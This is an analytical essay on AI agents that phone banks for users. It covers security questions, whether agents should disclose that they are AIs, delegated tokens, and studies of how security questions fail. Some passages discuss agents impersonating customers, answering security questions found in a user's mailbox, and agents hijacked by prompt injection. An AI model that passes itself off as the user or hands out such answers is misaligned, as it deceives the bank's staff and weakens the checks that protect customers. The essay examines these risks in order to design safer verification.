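This is plausible, but the evidence from these products is indirect. Claude in Chrome has a mode in which the user approves every action, but the newer version of its side panel defaults to a mode in which Claude screens its own actions and asks less often. Anthropic presents this default as a way to work without interruptions, so it evidently expects users to find constant requests tiresome. A reviewer, in TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension, and it delivered convenience*, let Claude work across several tabs without supervising even the password submissions, and admitted that Claude might log in to an account unnoticed,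 though this is only one person's experience. OpenAI's tests measure whether the agent asks, not whether a real user reads the question.

Google tells users to review confirmation requests closely, but it also says its agent can make the mistake of asking them to take over when they don't need to, and each needless request makes the next one easier to ignore.

The natural reply is to hand over to the user only for identity checks. An agent that books restaurants and compares flights will rarely face one, so the request will be unusual enough for the user to notice. The user also has to join the call and say the pet's name, so they are less likely to approve without thinking than if they only had to tap a button. A person in a hurry can still give the right answer to a fraudster, though, and the benefit of the extra effort disappears if the app fills in the answer and the user only has to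 approve it.

### When the user reads out what the agent found

Suppose the user joins the call, doesn't remember which hotel it was, and reads the name from a message the agent has just sent. The bank hears a human voice, but the answer came from the same search the agent would have used on its own, so the handover did not make the question a better test of the customer's memory.

Handing the question to the customer still brings them into the call. They learn that the agent is disputing a charge and can stop it if it has picked the wrong one, and the employee can ask them a follow-up question. Customers could always look things up during a call, so the bank is no worse off than before. The agent can preserve a little more of the test by searching only after the customer has tried to remember and asked for help.

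All this depends on the bank knowing that the agent has handed the call to the customer. An employee who hears a voice correctly name the hotel can't tell whether the customer has just joined the call or the agent is using a clone of the customer's voice. If the agent never said it was an AI, the employee has no reason to think anyone new has joined.

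## The case for saying "I am an agent" and showing proof of permission

The agent can avoid that confusion most simply by saying at the start of the call that it is an AI and who it is calling for. People who favour this policy would then let the bank choose the check. The bank knows what its question is for and may have to cover the loss if a thief gets through, so it is better placed than the agent to decide whether a pet's name is still a useful check when the caller is an AI.

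An agent that says it is one can ask the bank what it will accept, rather than always fetching the user and so deciding for the bank that only the customer will do. Some banks will want the customer in person, others will accept a tap in their app, and a few may accept the hotel's name from the agent.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, made an early version of this proposal in 2024. It wanted agents to show credentials and proof of authorisation for certain kinds of action, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents, privacy, and authentication examined in new report*. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) argues that agents should stop impersonating users and act under delegated authority that a company can check. Pattison and colleagues' transparency principle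 also requires this.

### Case A with a declared agent

The agent might open the call with "I'm an AI agent calling for your customer Dana Reed, who wants to dispute a card charge. I can't prove that by phone, so how would you like to check?"

Suppose the employee still asks for the name of the hotel. The agent gives it and says it found the receipt in the customer's mailbox. The employee now knows that the answer shows access to a mailbox, and can decide whether that is enough for a dispute in which any refund would go back to the customer's own card. The employee would be right to want more proof before changing the customer's address.

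The pet's name needs more care because the bank will keep using it after the call. Even if the bank accepts it from an agent, the customer may not want the agent to give it, so the agent needs the customer's approval too. The employee may also be waiving a rule that only a manager can waive. The agent can't know this, but it has told the truth, and a recording of the call would show who made the decision.

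Suppose the employee replies that only the customer can answer security questions. The agent can bring the user onto the line or ask the bank to call the user. It can also ask what it may do without passing the check, such as finding out the deadline for disputes and which documents the bank wants, and then leave the rest to the user. Under this policy, it can't hang up, call back and answer as the customer. If agents say they are agents only when it's convenient, a bank can't rely on anything they say about themselves.

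In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends three checks when an agent identifies itself as one. The organisation should verify who runs the agent, confirm that the user's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and apply its own limits, including asking the user to confirm again before anything unusual or irreversible. It should give a reason if it refuses and send the user a receipt if it agrees. Loosemore is writing about online services, but a bank employee on the phone would want to know much the same things.

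### Apps that logged in as their customers

Banks have already had a long argument about software that poses as the customer. Personal finance apps such as Mint, and data companies such as Yodlee, gathered a customer's balances from several banks onto one screen. Many did this by storing the customer's bank passwords. In a notice to customers, the US broker Charles Schwab explains that such software "logs into the financial institution's site as that user" and reads the account. The industry calls this screen scraping.

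Security questions got in the way, and Yodlee applied for a patent on a way past them in 2013. The application, *Financial Account Authentication* by Agrawal, Govindarajan and Ramesh (2015), sets out these steps:

1. Yodlee's server logs in to the bank with the stored username and password. The bank responds with a challenge question, such as the customer's mother's maiden name.
2. If the customer has already given Yodlee the answer, the server sends it to the bank.
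3. If not, the server copies the question, puts it to the customer in the app, and stores the reply for next time.
4. Once inside the account, the server can open the customer's profile page and copy any other security questions listed there, with their answers if the page shows them.

The application also covers copying the cookie that a bank uses to recognise the customer's own computer, since banks generally don't ask security questions when they recognise the computer.

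A patent application doesn't prove that the company used the method it describes. But *Screen scraping angst is overblown*, an American Banker opinion piece defending the practice, says that a bank's personal background questions would typically also protect customers who came through another company's product. That suggests some products were passing the questions on. In Yodlee's design, the customer normally supplied each answer for this purpose, while the agent in case A may find the answer by itself. Either way, the bank receives a correct answer from a computer that has logged in or called as the customer.

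The apps were useful, but a stored password is an imprecise way to give permission. Stripe's *Screen scraping vs. APIs* explains that whoever holds the password has the same broad access as the customer, whereas a bank can limit a token to one function, such as confirming a balance, and can shut it off without making the customer change the password. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that criminals also used the apps, testing stolen passwords on bank websites and entering the ones that worked into apps connected to Mint, Plaid, Yodlee and similar services.

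### Access under the app's own name

European Union payment rules that mostly took effect on 14 September 2019 required banks to let outside payment companies reach customers' accounts, either through the ordinary online banking site or through a separate interface built for software. In return, the companies had to identify themselves with a qualified certificate, a digital document that certifies the holder's identity, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Finextra's *The eIDAS Challenge for TPPs under PSD2* says the purpose is to let the bank recognise that a particular regulated company, not the customer, is using the account.

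The rules also cover contractors. In a published answer, the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that a technical firm connecting to a bank for a payment company must present the payment company's certificate, so that the bank can tell whom the connection is for. When an AI agent makes a phone call through another firm's voice service, whoever answers likewise needs to be able to tell whom the call is for.

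These rules still allowed a form of screen scraping. Financial IT's *PSD2 Myth Debunking* quotes the EBA as saying that access through the customer's interface "without identification" would no longer be allowed, and concludes that an app could keep reading the same pages if it first identified itself in a recognised way. Disclosure in case A is a similar compromise, because the agent can still make the call and argue for the refund, provided the bank knows it is dealing with an AI agent.

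Elsewhere the change was messier. Sophos' *Financial tech firms disagree on ban of customer data screen scraping* credits the UK's Open Banking scheme with a standard way to share data without sharing passwords, but reports that some people in the Australian industry objected to a scraping ban because small companies couldn't afford to build the alternative. In the US, companies moved away from scraping largely by private agreement. Yodlee's *Why screen scraping still rules roost data connectivity* reports that Plaid promised to have 75% of its traffic on banks' software interfaces by the end of 2021. It also reports that some customers lost access to data in the switch because the new interface left out accounts that scraping had covered.

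This history only partly supports disclosure. The apps won their customers by logging in as them, and banks were slow to offer anything better. American Banker's *If banks fear screen scraping why are they fighting the alternative*, another opinion piece, criticizes banks for resisting software interfaces while also acting against apps that scraped. If the apps had waited for permission, the banks might have had little reason to build a proper way for them to connect. Someone who thinks AI agents should be free to answer silently can fairly make the same argument.

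But banks knew about the apps well enough to fight them, whereas a voice agent that passes for the customer puts no pressure on anyone. The EU also required banks to give access to companies that identified themselves. An agent that declares itself to a bank today generally gets no such right.

### What a delegated credential contains

Most designs for a delegated credential build on OAuth, the standard behind the screen where you allow an app to see your calendar. The app gets a token instead of your password. The token is usually a short signed record of what the app may do, which the calendar service can check.

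*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the user, and whoever receives it can't tell the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token identifies both. The issuer can restrict an impersonation token to a single use or a few minutes, but the bank would still believe that the customer was acting. Limiting what an agent can do therefore doesn't remove the need for it to identify itself.

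A simplified delegation token for case A might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":    "Example Bank login service",
  "aud":    "Example Bank disputes desk",
  "sub":    "customer 48213",
  "act":    { "sub": "agent 7F2C, run by Example Assistant Ltd" },
  "scope":  "read_charge open_dispute",
  "charge": "hotel payment, 12 March, card ending 4417",
  "exp":    "14:30 today"
}
```

The first two fields name the token's issuer and the only department that should accept it. The `sub` field (for subject) identifies the customer, and `act` (for actor) identifies the agent. The scope lets the agent look at the charge and open a dispute, but not move money or change an address. The `charge` field is an addition for this example, and a real token would give the expiry time as a number of seconds. The login service signs the whole record, so the agent can't widen its own permission undetected.

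To get such a token, the user first signs in to the bank and approves the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of agent standards, describes how the agent then presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the bank's server issues a new token that identifies the user and the agent separately.

The agent doesn't need the pet's name because the customer has already proved who they are by signing in themselves, using whatever login method the bank trusts. The customer has also told the bank what the agent may do, so when the agent calls, the bank only has to check that the token is genuine and covers the request.

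Expiry limits the damage if someone steals the token, but a token that lasts thirty minutes is useless after forty minutes on hold. The user should also be able to revoke the permission early. In case A this is fairly easy because the bank both issues and checks the token, so it can look up whether the customer has cancelled it. Revocation is harder when an agent passes part of its task to other agents. South calls it "largely unsolved" in such chains, because a cancellation may not reach every token already passed along, and suggests capping the number of times an agent can use a credential. The cap could be low for a single dispute, which shouldn't need many uses.

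Even a valid token may not show that the agent is an AI. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that current standards have no agreed way to mark an identity as a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent, and proposes a field for it. Without that field, a daughter and a chatbot could present tokens that look alike. An organisation that insists on a live person, as Fidelis Care does, would still need the agent to say that it is an AI.

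A token also doesn't show that the agent is doing what its user wants. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection still holds the same token. Loosemore therefore wants the organisation to enforce the limits itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, divides the work in the same way: credentials record the permission, and the service receiving the request must enforce it.

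### Standards and pilots in late 2026

Token exchange is an established standard, but the parts specific to AI agents are unfinished. McGuinness's proposal is one person's draft and was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, set up a working group, chaired by people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, on how agents should authenticate. One of its aims is to let a service verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits.

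South also describes Web Bot Auth, a proposal for agents to sign their requests to websites. A website can then tell which company runs the agent, but the signature doesn't show what a particular customer has allowed.

Payments are further along. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which is already in live use and lets a merchant authenticate an agent. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports on a pilot in which agents pay invoices that a business has approved. The payments company Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and another company, BILL, completes the payment.

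Daly also describes a test by Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account and could ask for currency trades. Kinexys's agent verified the other agent's identity and authority, checked each request against a signed mandate, and then made the trade, passed it to a human or refused it. A bank's disputes desk would need much the same procedure. But these are arrangements between businesses that set up the connection in advance, and none of them covers a consumer's agent phoning about a hotel charge.

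The UK has no common system for an agent to identify itself and prove it has permission. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the country has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of companies that run agents. A firm therefore can't tell a customer's agent from an impersonator. Payment companies and suppliers of workplace login systems are developing separate standards that don't work together. *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026) reports that the banks' trade body has asked for clearer rules.

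### When the bank can't read a token

On an ordinary phone line, an agent can say it is authorised but can't prove it, because most call centres have no way to receive a token during a conversation. Anyone can make the same claim, including a thief with a synthetic voice.

Defenders of disclosure can accept all of this. Saying "I am an agent" tells the employee what kind of caller is on the line, but the employee still has to check the permission. Thieves could exploit a bank that relaxed its checks for callers who said this, but they would gain nothing by saying it if the bank checked more carefully in response.

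The best check available by phone is probably for the bank to contact the customer itself. It can ring the number on file, or it can send a prompt to the customer's phone. The standard for such prompts is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA. In the ordinary version, the agent sends a request to the login service, which asks the user for approval on a device the user registered earlier and then issues the agent a token. A bank could adapt this to case A:

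1. The agent says that it is an AI, names the customer and explains which charge it is calling about.
2. The employee sends a request from the bank's own system.
3. The customer's phone shows a message such as "An AI agent is calling us to dispute your hotel payment of 12 March. Did you ask it to?"
4. The customer approves with a fingerprint or PIN.
5. The approval appears on the employee's screen, and the agent carries on with the dispute.

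The bank must send the prompt to a number or device it already has on file. If it accepted one from the agent, a thief could supply an accomplice's. The customer's approval is then far better evidence of permission than the pet's name, because it comes through a separate channel and applies to this particular errand. The prompt also suits people for whom a handover wouldn't work, since they only have to read a sentence and tap a button.

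The customer doesn't have to be free during the call, because CIBA lets users respond at their convenience, as South points out. The bank could record the dispute as pending and open it when the customer approves. A thief with the customer's unlocked phone could also approve the prompt. Frequent prompts would again tempt people to approve without reading, so a bank should save them for important requests.

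Small firms are less likely to have any of this. A dentist or a landlord won't be running a login service, but can ring the customer back, which is often good enough. Mills expects smaller firms to bear disproportionate costs if they have to support several rival standards. Loosemore thinks the early payment schemes show that delegation can work, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will carry over to benefits, health, housing and complaints.

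### When disclosure gets the agent blocked

An agent that identifies itself is easier to turn away, as the bans and refusals described earlier show. But some agents are blocked because they haven't identified themselves. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious to a fraud system, even though it is routine for an agent. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that many payment requests in quick succession can set off alerts, and suggests that firms feed an agent's identity token into their fraud checks. Disclosure could help the user in these cases if the bank's system can read the token.

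Disclosure doesn't help when the bank has decided not to deal with agents, even if the agent has a valid token. South foresees a two-tier web that admits identified agents and restricts anonymous ones. That would reward honesty only where companies choose to admit agents that identify themselves. Until they do, or a law like the EU's requires them to, users of honest agents will sometimes have to make the phone call themselves.

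Even if every honest agent declared itself, a bank couldn't assume that everyone else was human. Loosemore expects many agents to work inside the customer's own browser or app, where they may look exactly like the customer. The briefing therefore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, but not that a person pressed the buttons. It also advises them to ask for fresh confirmation before consequential actions, even when no agent has declared itself. At a bank that followed this advice, the customer in case A would get the same prompt whether or not the agent said it was an AI, so the agent would have little reason to hide that it was one.

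## What a correct answer to a fixed security question shows

One argument for letting agents answer security questions is that the questions no longer work as a safeguard, since strangers can guess the answers and relatives already know them. If so, an agent that gives a bank the name of its user's first pet does little to weaken that safeguard. Researchers have measured how often other people answer correctly and how often users do. Users' success rate matters just as much, because a question that nobody can answer can't identify the user.

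### Guesses by acquaintances

In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used for resetting email passwords. Participants answered the questions, and people they knew tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants wouldn't have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. Press coverage quoted in *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* puts the figure for trusted acquaintances at 28%.

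Someone who didn't know a participant could guess 13% of the answers correctly by trying the five most popular answers from other participants, though Schechter and colleagues attributed this partly to the participants coming from the same area.

Letting people write their own questions doesn't solve the problem. Just and Aspinall (2009), in *Personal Choice and Challenge Questions*, collected questions from a large group of students. Many chose questions with few likely answers but still believed that a stranger would fail to answer them. Asking several questions made most of the students markedly safer. But even though the students were young and had chosen their own questions, they made mistakes in their answers more often than the researchers thought desirable.

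### Guesses and memory at Google

In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), Bonneau, Caron and colleagues studied hundreds of millions of answers that Google users had registered and about 11 million attempts to recover an account in 2013. The answers were generally much easier to guess than passwords.

Bursztein and Caron (2015) give examples from the study in *New Research*. Guessing "pizza" would match an English speaker's favourite food 19.7% of the time. With ten guesses, an attacker would get a Korean speaker's city of birth 39% of the time. Attackers can learn which answers are popular without Google's records. A blog summary with the same title as the study, *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2016), describes how the researchers paid 1,000 people online to answer two of the questions. This took less than a day, cost $100, and produced a very good list of guesses.

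Some users lie to make their answers harder to guess, but they tend to choose the same lies, which makes guessing easier overall. When the question asks for a frequent flyer number, an ideal attacker would guess an English speaker's registered answer on the first try 4.2% of the time, though a real number should be almost impossible to guess. Bursztein and Caron write that 37% of people lie to make their answers harder to guess, but according to the paper's abstract, it is 37% of those who admitted giving fake answers.

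Users also often forgot their answers. When they needed them, 40% of English-speaking US users couldn't recall them, whereas more than 80% could use a reset code sent by text message. Recall was lowest for the questions whose answers were potentially hardest to guess. Users recalled their father's middle name 76% of the time, their first phone number 55%, their library card number 22% and their frequent flyer number 9%.

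Asking two questions helps less than one might hope. Bursztein and Caron calculate that an attacker with ten guesses would get both a user's city of birth and father's middle name 1% of the time, but that users would remember both only 59% of the time. Multiplying the rates for the separate questions gives the same figures, but this assumes that getting one answer right doesn't make getting the other right more likely. That assumption may be reasonable for a stranger, but a cousin who knows where the user was born probably knows the father's middle name too.

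Bonneau and colleagues note in their conference slides that a correct answer to a security question wasn't enough to recover a Google account. They think such questions still have some use in combination with other signals. They also mention that someone broke into Sarah Palin's Yahoo account in 2008 by answering questions about her date of birth and where she met her spouse.

### Security questions against real hijackers

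Guessing studies don't show what thieves do. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examines how more than 350,000 hijacking attempts fared against fourteen checks that Google uses when a login or account recovery seems suspicious. The checks include security questions, codes sent by text and prompts on the user's phone. About 300,000 of the attempts came from bots, 50,867 from phishers (thieves who trick people into typing their details into fake pages), and 453 from attackers targeting particular victims. The study also sampled 1.2 million challenges shown to ordinary users.

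Security questions stopped 93% of the phishers' attempts, with a margin of error of four points, which is close to the 99% for a prompt on the user's phone. The best-known result, that knowledge-based checks stopped as few as 10%, is for a question about where the user had last logged in.

Phishers skipped the security question in 38% of cases, and when they answered it, they were wrong 78% of the time. Doerfler and colleagues attribute this to victims who couldn't remember the right answer when they filled in the fake page. Their forgetting protected them, and an agent that searched the mailbox and entered the correct answer on the fake page would remove that protection.

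Doerfler and colleagues give no figure for security questions against targeted attackers, so we can't use the 93% to judge how well the questions work against a former husband or a determined stalker. The questions also stopped many genuine users. Those who typed an answer at login got it right 78% of the time, but during account recovery, when people had often forgotten their password as well, only 38% got it right.

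### The theft of US tax transcripts

Thieves do much better when they already have the victim's records. In 2015, taxpayers could download their tax information from Get Transcript, an online service run by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Nextgov's *After Transcript Hack, IRS Still Evaluates Stronger Sign-On Measures* (2015) reports that users had to answer questions generated by a credit reporting agency, among other steps. Like fixed security questions, these relied on the assumption that only the taxpayer would know the answers.

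The IRS took its Get Transcript service down in May 2015 and at first believed that criminals had reached the records of about 104,000 taxpayers, according to Accounting Today's *IRS Didn't Help All Taxpayers Affected by 'Get Transcript' Data Breach*. The estimate eventually rose to 724,000 accounts, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen IRS's Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016).

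An earlier audit by the inspector general found 620,931 potentially affected taxpayers whom the IRS had missed, and that criminals had got into 355,262 of their accounts, or 57%, according to Journal of Accountancy. This isn't a pass rate for the questions alone, since there were other steps and a thief may have tried more than once, but it is close to the 60% of English-speaking US Google users who could recall their own answers.

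After the breach, the IRS paid about $39 million in refunds on some 13,000 questionable tax returns, though it didn't yet know how many the real taxpayers had filed. According to Journal of Accountancy, the inspector general told Congress that data breaches, online shopping and the amount of personal information freely available on the internet had made such questions less secure.

### NIST's position

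The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the identity rules for US federal agencies, and other organisations can choose to follow them. In the current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), knowledge-based authentication "does not constitute an acceptable secret for digital authentication". The companion volumes add three more specific rules, in which "SHALL NOT" marks a prohibition and "MAY" a permission:

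- When someone enrols, the identity provider "SHALL NOT" use such questions to verify that the applicant is who they claim to be.
- When someone chooses a password, the website "SHALL NOT" prompt them to set up security questions. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* uses the name of a first pet as its example.
- An identity provider "MAY" still use knowledge-based checks as part of its fraud management programme.

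NIST dropped security questions as a way to log in before its 2025 edition. *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the answers are often "private but not secret" and that people give the same ones to several sites. Companies often have to store the answers in readable form, because a customer who registered "Central High" may later say "Central High School". The 2025 edition is stricter about enrolment than NIST (2022), which still allowed knowledge-based verification with restrictions.

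These rules don't directly prohibit what the bank does in case A, because they bind federal agencies and cover people logging in to systems over a network, not conversations with bank employees. They also don't settle what an agent may do. In the volume on logging in, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) hold users responsible for keeping their login secrets to themselves. But they say the protections are meant to stop theft, not willing disclosure, which few technical controls can prevent.

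Some companies still asked security questions in 2025 and 2026, but good figures on how many are scarce. The US bank that took the AI agent's call in 2025 evidently asked them, and Porter's 2026 explainer treats them as a normal part of call-centre work.

In 2022 NIST advised people to have a password manager generate random answers for sites that still use security questions. A random answer is much harder to guess than a pet's name, and it won't turn up in an old message to a sister. An agent with access to the password manager could still find it.

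### How much a right answer should change the bank's mind

A correct answer is evidence that the user is speaking only to the extent that the user is more likely to give it than someone else. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance of a right answer from the user divided by the chance of one from another person. The bank can then update its odds that the caller is the user:

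odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Suppose 99 in every 100 callers who claim to be a particular kind of customer are telling the truth, so the odds are 99 to 1. If truthful callers are five times as likely as impostors to answer correctly, a ratio of 5, then a correct answer raises the odds to 495 to 1. If both are equally likely to answer correctly, a ratio of 1, the bank learns nothing from a correct answer and the odds stay at 99 to 1.

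The studies by Schechter and colleagues and at Google give these rough ratios:

| Who might be answering instead | User is right | Other person is right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, ten guesses at city of birth | 79% | 6.9% | 11 |
| Stranger, five most popular answers | 80% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Stranger, ten guesses at father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% | 5.1 |
| Acquaintance the user wouldn't trust with a password | 80% | 17% | 4.7 |
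| Acquaintance the user would trust | 80% | 28% | 2.9 |
| Stranger, one guess at frequent flyer number | 9% | 4.2% | 2.1 |

The 80% is the share of answers that participants in the study by Schechter and colleagues still remembered after six months. Google's users remembered a smaller share. A bank employee is unlikely to allow ten guesses, so the ratios against strangers may be higher on the phone. The frequent flyer number comes last because so few users remember it that a correct answer is only about twice as likely from the user as from a stranger making one guess.

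In data from Doerfler and colleagues, users logging in from unfamiliar devices passed 48% of security questions and phishers passed 7%, a ratio of about 7. Among those who typed an answer, the ratio is only about 3.5.

A thief who can read the user's mailbox can search it for the answer instead of guessing. Nobody seems to have measured how often a mailbox contains the name of its owner's first pet. If a search finds the name with probability *m*, and the user remembers it 80% of the time, the user is 80%/*m* times as likely as the thief to answer correctly. When *m* is 20%, that ratio is 4, so a correct answer is still useful evidence. The ratio falls to 2 when *m* is 40%, and to 1 when *m* is 80%.

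If *m* is above 80%, a correct answer raises the probability that the thief is answering, because the user forgets more often than the search fails. At Google, where about 60% of English-speaking US users remembered their answers, the threshold would be about 60%. *m* is probably already above the threshold for people who keep their security answers somewhere a thief can search, such as a mailbox or a note to themselves.

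### A permitted agent and a thief with the same mailbox

In case A the caller is software, so the bank also needs to know whether the customer sent it. Suppose the customer's agent searches the mailbox for the pet's name and finds it with probability *m*. A thief who has broken into the same mailbox and runs the same software also finds it with probability *m*. The likelihood ratio is *m*/*m*, or 1, whether the name is easy or hard to find.

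A correct answer is evidence that the caller can read the mailbox, but it can't show that the customer allowed the call. If one in ten AI callers works for a thief, so does one in ten of those who answer correctly.

This calculation assumes that both callers only search the mailbox. An honest agent can also ask its user when the search fails. If *m* is 40% and the user remembers the name 80% of the time, the agent answers correctly 88% of the time (40% from the mailbox, plus 80% of the remaining 60%). The thief still succeeds 40% of the time, so the ratio rises to 2.2. A correct answer is then evidence of permission, but only because the agent can reach the user, which the bank can do itself with a prompt to the user's phone.

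A mailbox thief can also defeat some of the bank's other checks. If the bank emails a code as well as asking about the pet, it may mistake the two for separate pieces of evidence. NIST counts a PIN and a password together as a single factor because both are things a person knows. An emailed code and an answer found in old email overlap even more, because a thief can get both in one break-in.

### Whether an honest agent's answer does any harm

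Most of the ratios in the table are between about 3 and 11, which makes a correct answer useful to a bank that also checks the caller's number and recent account activity. This is evidence against the view that the test is already broken and an agent's answer can do no harm, although the tax theft and NIST's rules support that view. The test fails badly against thieves who have the mailbox or similar records, so its overall value depends on how common those thieves are.

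Suppose users answer correctly 80% of the time, strangers 13%, and thieves with access to the user's mailbox 80%. If no thief has the mailbox, users are 6.2 times as likely as thieves to answer correctly. That ratio falls to 4.4 if 8% of thieves have it, and to 1.7 if half do. The 8% comes from Doerfler and colleagues, who found that phishers passed 8% of the checks that sent a code to a backup email address. Some had probably tricked the victim into passing on the code, so fewer than 8% may have had the mailbox. The figure is also from 2018 and covers backup accounts, which may be harder or easier to break into than the mailbox an agent uses.

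A thief is no more likely to know the pet's name because an honest agent has told the bank, so it is also an overstatement to say that agents remove whatever protection was left. If anything, honest agents make the answer better at distinguishing customers from strangers, because they help real customers who would have forgotten it. If agents raised customers' success rate from 80% to 95% in the example, the ratio of that rate to strangers' success rate would rise from 6.2 to 7.3.

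The bank would lose some of its other clues instead. A synthetic voice or an answer that comes too quickly can make an employee suspicious. If thousands of real customers sent agents that posed as them, employees would have to ignore those clues or keep turning real customers away. Agents that say they are agents do less damage, because employees can still treat an undeclared synthetic voice as suspicious.

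An agent that answers security questions for whoever is logged in will also answer them for a thief who takes over an account where the agent is already connected to the mail. If the agent refused, the thief could still search the mailbox by hand, but the extra time matters to criminals who go after hundreds of thousands of people, as the tax thieves did.

A single honest agent giving a pet's name therefore does the bank very little harm. The harm comes when undeclared agents are so common that the bank can no longer learn anything from a caller sounding like a machine, or when thieves can use the same agents to search for answers in bulk.

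### What data would settle it

Of the missing numbers, *m* is the easiest to measure. Researchers could ask volunteers to register answers to common security questions, wait six months, and then have an agent search the volunteers' mailboxes for the answers while the volunteers try to remember them. This would show how often a thief with access to the mailbox would succeed, and whether the agent finds the right answer more often than the owner remembers it.

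Banks would have to supply the remaining data. Their fraud records could show how many thieves had access to the customer's email, and how many thieves a security question stopped after every other check had let them through. A bank could also skip the question on a random half of its low-risk calls and compare fraud losses between the two halves. If losses were no higher without the question, it wasn't protecting much on those calls.

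Measuring the effect of agents that pass for customers is harder, because the bank doesn't know which callers are agents. Agent companies could give the bank a list of their agents' calls afterwards. The bank could then check whether its employees got worse at spotting fraud as these calls became more common.

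## Questions about recent life when a machine keeps the records

Researchers turned to autobiographical questions such as "Whom did you call yesterday?" because the answer goes out of date within a day, a stranger can't find it on social media, and a phone records it without any setup by the user. A first pet's name doesn't change, so anyone who learns it can use it for years. According to *Evaluating knowledge-based security questions for fallback authentication*, most recent studies of account recovery have concentrated on generated questions.

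A student quoted in *Evaluating smartphone-based dynamic security questions for fallback authentication* (Albayram and Khan, 2016) had a former boyfriend who still knew all the student's passwords, their mother's maiden name and their pet's name after the breakup. The student thought questions about phone use would have shut him out much sooner, because habits change faster than pets' names do.

In *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, Mattukat and Lichter (2026) say a benefit of generated questions is that users can't prepare or share the answers in advance. The drawbacks they list are that users forget, the data raises privacy problems, and some people have no suitable records. They don't mention a stand-in who holds the records. But someone who connects an agent to their mail and messages has in effect shared the answers before the questions are written.

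### How much people remember of their own day

Das, Hayashi and Hong (2013), in *Exploring Capturable Everyday Memory for Autobiographical Authentication*, looked for facts that a phone can record and its owner can remember. They put an app on the phones of 24 people for two weeks. Each evening, the participants used it to answer questions about the previous 24 hours, such as who had called at a certain time, where they had been, or which app they had been using. They gave 2,167 answers and got about 64% right, even though they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Another 8% were near misses, such as naming an app they had used half an hour later.

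People did better on calls, texts and places than on apps and websites. They were overconfident, and most often gave their answers the highest confidence rating. An answer took 22 seconds on average.

If a user has a 64% chance of getting each question right, and one answer doesn't affect the next, they would get five in a row right only about 11% of the time. A bank that required five correct answers would therefore turn away most of its real customers.

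Questions about less recent events are harder still. In *Geographical Security Questions for Fallback Authentication* (2019), Addas, Thorpe and Salehi-Abari tested GeoSQ, an app that asks users to mark on a map where they were at ten particular times in the past week or so. To pass, users had to mark at least seven of the ten locations to within 200 metres. The 36 participants got about half the questions right, and only 11.7% of them passed.

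People remember places better when they choose them. In *Where Have You Been?*, Hang, De Luca and colleagues (2015) let users set their own questions about places in their past. After six months, the system still correctly classified 92% of users and impostors, even though answers had to be within 30 metres of the right location. But these are again fixed questions, with answers that don't expire. They might still suit users with AI agents better than questions about recent life, since a phone is less likely to have a record of a place that mattered to someone twenty years ago.

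### Friends and partners as impostors

Das and colleagues only simulated impostors, but Hang, De Luca and Hussmann recruited real ones for *I Know What You Did Last Week! Do You?* (2015). Hang's dissertation, *Exploiting Autobiographical Memory for Fallback Authentication on Smartphones* (2016), gives the details. In the first study, each of 19 users brought a partner, friend or acquaintance to the laboratory, and both answered multiple-choice questions about the user's phone activity. Users got 73.7% right and their companions 51.3%, while guessing would have given about 25%. Two of the users were best friends who acted as each other's impostor, so the correct answer to some questions about whom the user had called was the impostor's own name.

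The gap was wider in a follow-up with improved questions and 11 new users. Users got 87.9% right, people close to them 54.6%, and acquaintances 43.5%. Questions about newly installed apps separated users from impostors best.

The published abstract reports that a three-question test is 95.5% to 100% accurate. That is probably optimistic. Hang picked the best of 16,383 possible question combinations and measured their accuracy on the same 11 users, so some of their success may be luck.

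Albayram and Khan found a much wider gap between users' scores and other people's in a 30-day study of 24 students, whom they recruited in pairs of friends or partners. Each student answered questions about their own phone activity, that of the other person in their pair, and that of an unnamed stranger. On phone calls, users averaged 0.76, friends and partners 0.13, and strangers 0.008, where 1 means every answer was right. On locations, the averages were 0.69, 0.29 and 0.038. The gap may be wider partly because students had to type a name or mark a map, while Hang's impostors could pick from four options.

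In the GeoSQ study, partners got 3.5 of the ten places right on average, and 5.8% of them passed. Lowering the pass mark to five would have let in 61% of users, but also about 24% of partners.

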